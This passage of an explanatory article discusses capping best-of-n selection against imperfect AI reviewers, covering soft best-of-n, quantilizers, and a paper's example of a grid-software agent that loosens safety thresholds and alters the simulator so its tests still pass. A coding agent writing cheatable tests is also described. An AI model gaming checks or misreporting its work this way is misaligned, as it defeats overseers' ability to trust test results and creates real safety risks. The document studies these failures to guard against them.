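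Suppose that plans are good if their approval ranks between the 50th and 90th percentiles or in the top 0.1%, and worthless otherwise. The most approved draft is good 40% of the time with one draft, 61% with three, 5% with 40, and 63% with 1,000. A company that stopped testing at three drafts would miss the later rise, and with a different pattern of errors it could miss a later fall. It should therefore check the whole curve rather than assume that there is only one turning point.

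#### What HedgeTune needs to know

HedgeTune works without access to the planner's probabilities, but it needs true values for the calibration set. Khalaf and colleagues suggest that these values could come from an AI judge or from a reward model that is more accurate but too expensive for everyday use. A company could also use its audit results, provided the examiners rate the plans as well as check them for harm.

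Like the estimates from a single pool of drafts, HedgeTune's result can't reflect a harm too rare to appear in the set. The result could therefore be 1,000 drafts for a company whose harm limit is 25. The company should use the lower of the two numbers, which in this case is 25.

#### Results

The researchers first created an artificial flaw in the proxy score. A small language model wrote 60,000 summaries of one Reddit post. The proxy score matched the true score except for the top-scoring summaries, where the researchers reversed the relationship. As n increased, true value rose and then fell, and HedgeTune found the peak.

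They then ran a more realistic test with trained reward models. The gold model was AlpacaRM, which other researchers had trained on human preferences. The proxies had only 44 million parameters and were trained on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons, a quarter of which were mislabeled in some runs. Each proxy scored 12,600 responses to each of 800 requests. Where true value rose and then fell, the researchers could find a value of n that avoided the fall. Where the proxy conflicted with the gold model from the start, the best setting was no selection.

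This test shows that overoptimization is avoidable when someone can measure true value. It is weaker evidence of how often a company will need to avoid it, because most reviewers should be better than a 44-million-parameter model trained on faulty data.

### Picking less greedily

Soft best-of-n gives a company another way to limit selection. It picks each draft with a probability proportional to e^(score/λ), where λ is called the temperature. (Some papers, including Khalaf and colleagues', define λ the other way up.)

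Suppose four drafts score 7, 7.5, 8 and 9.

| Temperature λ | Score 7 | Score 7.5 | Score 8 | Score 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 1 | 8% | 13% | 21% | 58% |
| 10 | 23% | 24% | 25% | 28% |

At a low temperature, soft best-of-n is the same as ordinary best-of-n, and at a very high one it chooses almost at random. In Khalaf and colleagues' artificial test, the proxy was wrong about only the top 5% of summaries. Even so, soft best-of-n with a well-chosen temperature achieved about 10% more true value than ordinary best-of-n once there were 50 or more drafts.

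*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* proves that, as n grows, the method approaches the ideal trade-off between approval and KL divergence. If scores lie between 0 and 1, the KL divergence from the ideal distribution to the actual one is at most:

(1/n) × sinh²(1/(2λ))

With 64 drafts, this is only 0.02 nats at λ = 0.5, but 86 nats at λ = 0.1, which is useless as a guarantee. The method therefore gives a good guarantee for gentle selection, but not for selection close to ordinary best-of-n.

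Best-of-Poisson, a method from Khalaf and colleagues, also comes close to the ideal. It is best-of-n, except that the number of drafts is one plus a random number drawn from a Poisson distribution with mean μ. When the approval ranks are evenly spread, its KL divergence is within 0.007 nats of the lowest possible for the same average approval. It can make any plan at most μ + 1 times as likely, which is also the average number of drafts, so the company can count it against the cap in the same way as best-of-n.

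Soft best-of-n can also cap the density ratio however many drafts the planner writes. If the highest and lowest possible scores differ by R, no plan can become more likely by a factor of more than:

n / (1 + (n − 1) × e^(−R/λ))

This is because each of the other drafts has at least e^(−R/λ) times the weight of the one in question. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* proves that the KL divergence is at most the logarithm of the same expression. If λ is a third of R, the factor is at most 17 with 100 drafts and at most about 20 with any number. A company with a budget of 25 could therefore let its planner write any number of drafts.

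Selection this gentle achieves much less. If scores are evenly spread, the chosen plan would on average outscore about 72% of reference drafts, compared with 96% for best-of-25. The cap also holds only if the company makes the random choice itself, and only once, because otherwise the planner could redraw until it got a particular plan.

*Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* also tested soft selection on requests designed to provoke harmful answers, using an AI judge as a proxy for true value. When a weak reward model chose between the answers, quality fell at large n, and a higher temperature reduced the fall. The paper's theory suggests that ordinary best-of-n is preferable when the reward model makes no errors. A company should therefore have some evidence that its reviewer makes serious mistakes before it gives up some of that reviewer's approval by using soft selection.

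### What a cap costs

For ordinary tasks, how much a cap lowers plan quality depends on how much the plans would improve with more search. Under the normal model that Aouad and colleagues use, the average gain from best-of-n grows slowly, roughly with the square root of log n. The table shows the actual average gain for a perfect reviewer and the chance of finding a solution when only some drafts contain one.

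| Drafts (n) | Average gain (standard deviations) | Solution in 1 draft in 10 | Solution in 1 in 1,000 | Solution in 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2.0 | 93% | 2.5% | 0.0025% |
| 100 | 2.5 | almost 100% | 9.5% | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | almost 100% | 63% | 0.1% |
| 1 million | 4.9 | almost 100% | almost 100% | 63% |

With a limit of 25 drafts, the company gets about 40% of the gain it would get from a million, with one 40,000th of the work. If the reviewer is imperfect, the company gives up less true value by stopping early. The cap makes little difference for routine deliveries, where one draft in ten is good enough.

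A limit on the number of drafts matters a great deal if the company needs an unusual plan, such as the only workable way to supply a town after a flood. If one draft in 1,000 contains such a plan, a limit of 25 drafts gives a 2.5% chance of finding it. A more capable planner might produce such a plan in one draft out of ten, but the company would have to audit that planner before using it.

The cap is hardest to reconcile with selection at every step. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* analyses a simple case in which a plan's score is the average of the scores of its independent steps. In this case, choosing between whole plans becomes less efficient as plans get longer. For example, if a plan has ten steps whose values are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, choosing the best of four options at each step raises the total by 10.3 on average. Choosing the best of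 four whole plans requires generating the same amount of text but raises the total by only 3.3.

However, the density ratios multiply from step to step, so a limit of 25 would allow best-of-4 at only two steps. A company whose agents select on every turn, like those of Bhandari and colleagues, couldn't stay within that limit. It would have to show that serious harm could only come from a single step, or rely on other safeguards.

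### The case against limiting optimization

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* considers two kinds of agent that search less hard: quantilizers, and "satisficers", which take the first option that passes a threshold. Both rely on the idea that finding a way to exploit the score takes more search than finding the behaviour people want. But the paper argues that such limits restrict an agent's planning and execution in general, so the loss of performance would be significant and the limits probably wouldn't be "a cost-effective safety mitigation".

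This is a judgement, not an experimental result, and according to the paper, most methods of this kind have not been tried in the most advanced systems. The table above supports the judgement for problems with rare solutions, but much less for ordinary planning.

A selection budget is also narrower than a limit on planning, because it restricts only how many finished plans compete for approval. The planner can still calculate distances, check the weather and work out which trucks are free. In practice, planning and selection overlap, because a planner that works hard to cut costs is also working towards a high approval score. The tanker plan, for example, could come from an honest attempt to find the cheapest route.

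The DeepMind paper makes a more hopeful case for limiting how far ahead a system learns to plan. In this approach, training ignores an action's long-term results and rewards the action only if an overseer approves. Suppose a coding agent first writes tests and then writes a program to pass them. If training rewards the final result, the agent may learn to write tests that are easy to cheat. If the overseer judges the tests on their own merits, tests like these earn no special reward, because they don't look useful. This can prevent multi-step cheating even when the overseer wouldn't have noticed it.

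For plan review, though, this would still be selection against the reviewer, because a planner trained on approval at every step can learn to write steps that look better than they are. The paper acknowledges that a very powerful agent could still exploit approval feedback. The method may reduce the danger from combinations of steps, but selection within each step would still need a limit.

### The case for the right amount of capability

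*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) comes closer to recommending a limit. It examines an AI agent that pursues a fixed objective based only on outcomes. In its example, the agent writes software for an electricity grid and tries to minimize power cuts. Most power cuts happen because safety systems shut equipment down, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds. It then alters the simulator so that its software still passes the tests. Power cuts become less frequent, but the risk of a catastrophic blackout rises.

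The agent in their model knows its environment and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. The researchers compare it with two baselines:

- An *uninformed policy* knows nothing about the environment or about what people want. A robot with an untrained network in control would probably fall over and do no harm.
- An *uninformed objective* is a goal unrelated to what people want, pursued by a highly capable agent. The same robot, if it were superintelligent, might rearrange the world to suit a random goal.

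They count a result as catastrophic if its expected value is below a threshold V, which lies between the values of these two baselines.

#### How many bits a safe objective needs

Marklund and colleagues measure how much the proxy reveals about the true objective, using mutual information in bits. This is a lower limit on how much information people must provide to specify the proxy. They prove that an agent can reach the threshold only if:

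information in the proxy ≥ (1/a) × D

D is the KL divergence between two weighted coins, one that lands heads with probability V and the other with a probability just above the value of pursuing an uninformed objective. It roughly measures the information needed to identify one safe outcome. The other factor, a, is the highest probability, averaged over possible environments, with which a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome. If a is small, the agent needs a long list of safe outcomes, because most will turn out to be impossible.

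Suppose V is 0.5, the other coin lands heads one time in 1,000, and a is one in a million. D is then about 4 bits, and the proxy needs at least 4 million bits. A comparison between two plans provides at most one bit, so this would take at least 4 million comparisons, over ten times the 300,000 in Aouad and colleagues' largest experiment. Still, 4 million bits is half a megabyte, which is not an impossible amount of information. Marklund and colleagues argue that real cases need far more, because specifying a single outcome might take terabytes, and the list might need millions or billions of outcomes. Nobody has measured these quantities, so the theorem doesn't establish how much information a real reviewer would need.

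It also assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so learning one gives no information about the others. That is unrealistic, since someone who dislikes one chemical spill will dislike most others. A second theorem allows groups of outcomes to share a value, but still assumes that the groups are independent. The researchers leave more realistic forms of generalization to future work.

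#### Is capability the same as selection?

The theorem most relevant to selection budgets is Goldilocks' Law. Here the agent maximizes λ times its expected proxy reward, minus its KL divergence from the best uninformed policies, so a larger λ means harder optimization. The researchers prove that, however few bits people can provide, there is some proxy and some λ above zero for which the agent does better on average than any uninformed policy. The theorem requires finite sets of policies and outcomes, and some chance that the best uninformed policies differ in true value.

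"Capability" in this theorem is closely related to selection, since both use KL divergence from a reference distribution. But Marklund and colleagues start from uninformed policies, whereas the logistics company starts from the drafts of a competent planner. Those drafts may already be far from anything an uninformed policy would do, and a limit of 25 drafts does not reduce that distance. The information in the proxy is a separate quantity, also measured in bits, and more of it makes the proxy safer to optimize, whereas more selection makes the proxy's errors more dangerous.

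Goldilocks' Law guarantees only that a good combination of proxy and λ exists. It doesn't guarantee that every proxy has a good setting or that anyone can find one, and the improvement could be tiny. Because the theorem concerns expected value, it also sets no limit on rare disasters.

Marklund and colleagues agree with the DeepMind paper that limiting capability reduces the value an AI system can produce. They suggest that the agent keep learning what people want instead of pursuing an objective fixed at the start. A human reviewer can provide some of this learning by changing the criteria after a bad experience, but an AI reviewer that nobody updates is much closer to the fixed objective in their model.

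Much of the disagreement arises because each side compares a limited agent with something different. Marklund and colleagues compare it with having no useful AI at all, and show that it can do better. The DeepMind paper compares it with an unrestricted agent that has other safeguards, and focuses on how much performance would be lost. A logistics company that already gets decent plans from its staff could reasonably accept a limit of 25 drafts and still benefit from its planner. If its competitors search without limits and win contracts by finding cheaper routes, the company will find the limit much harder to keep.
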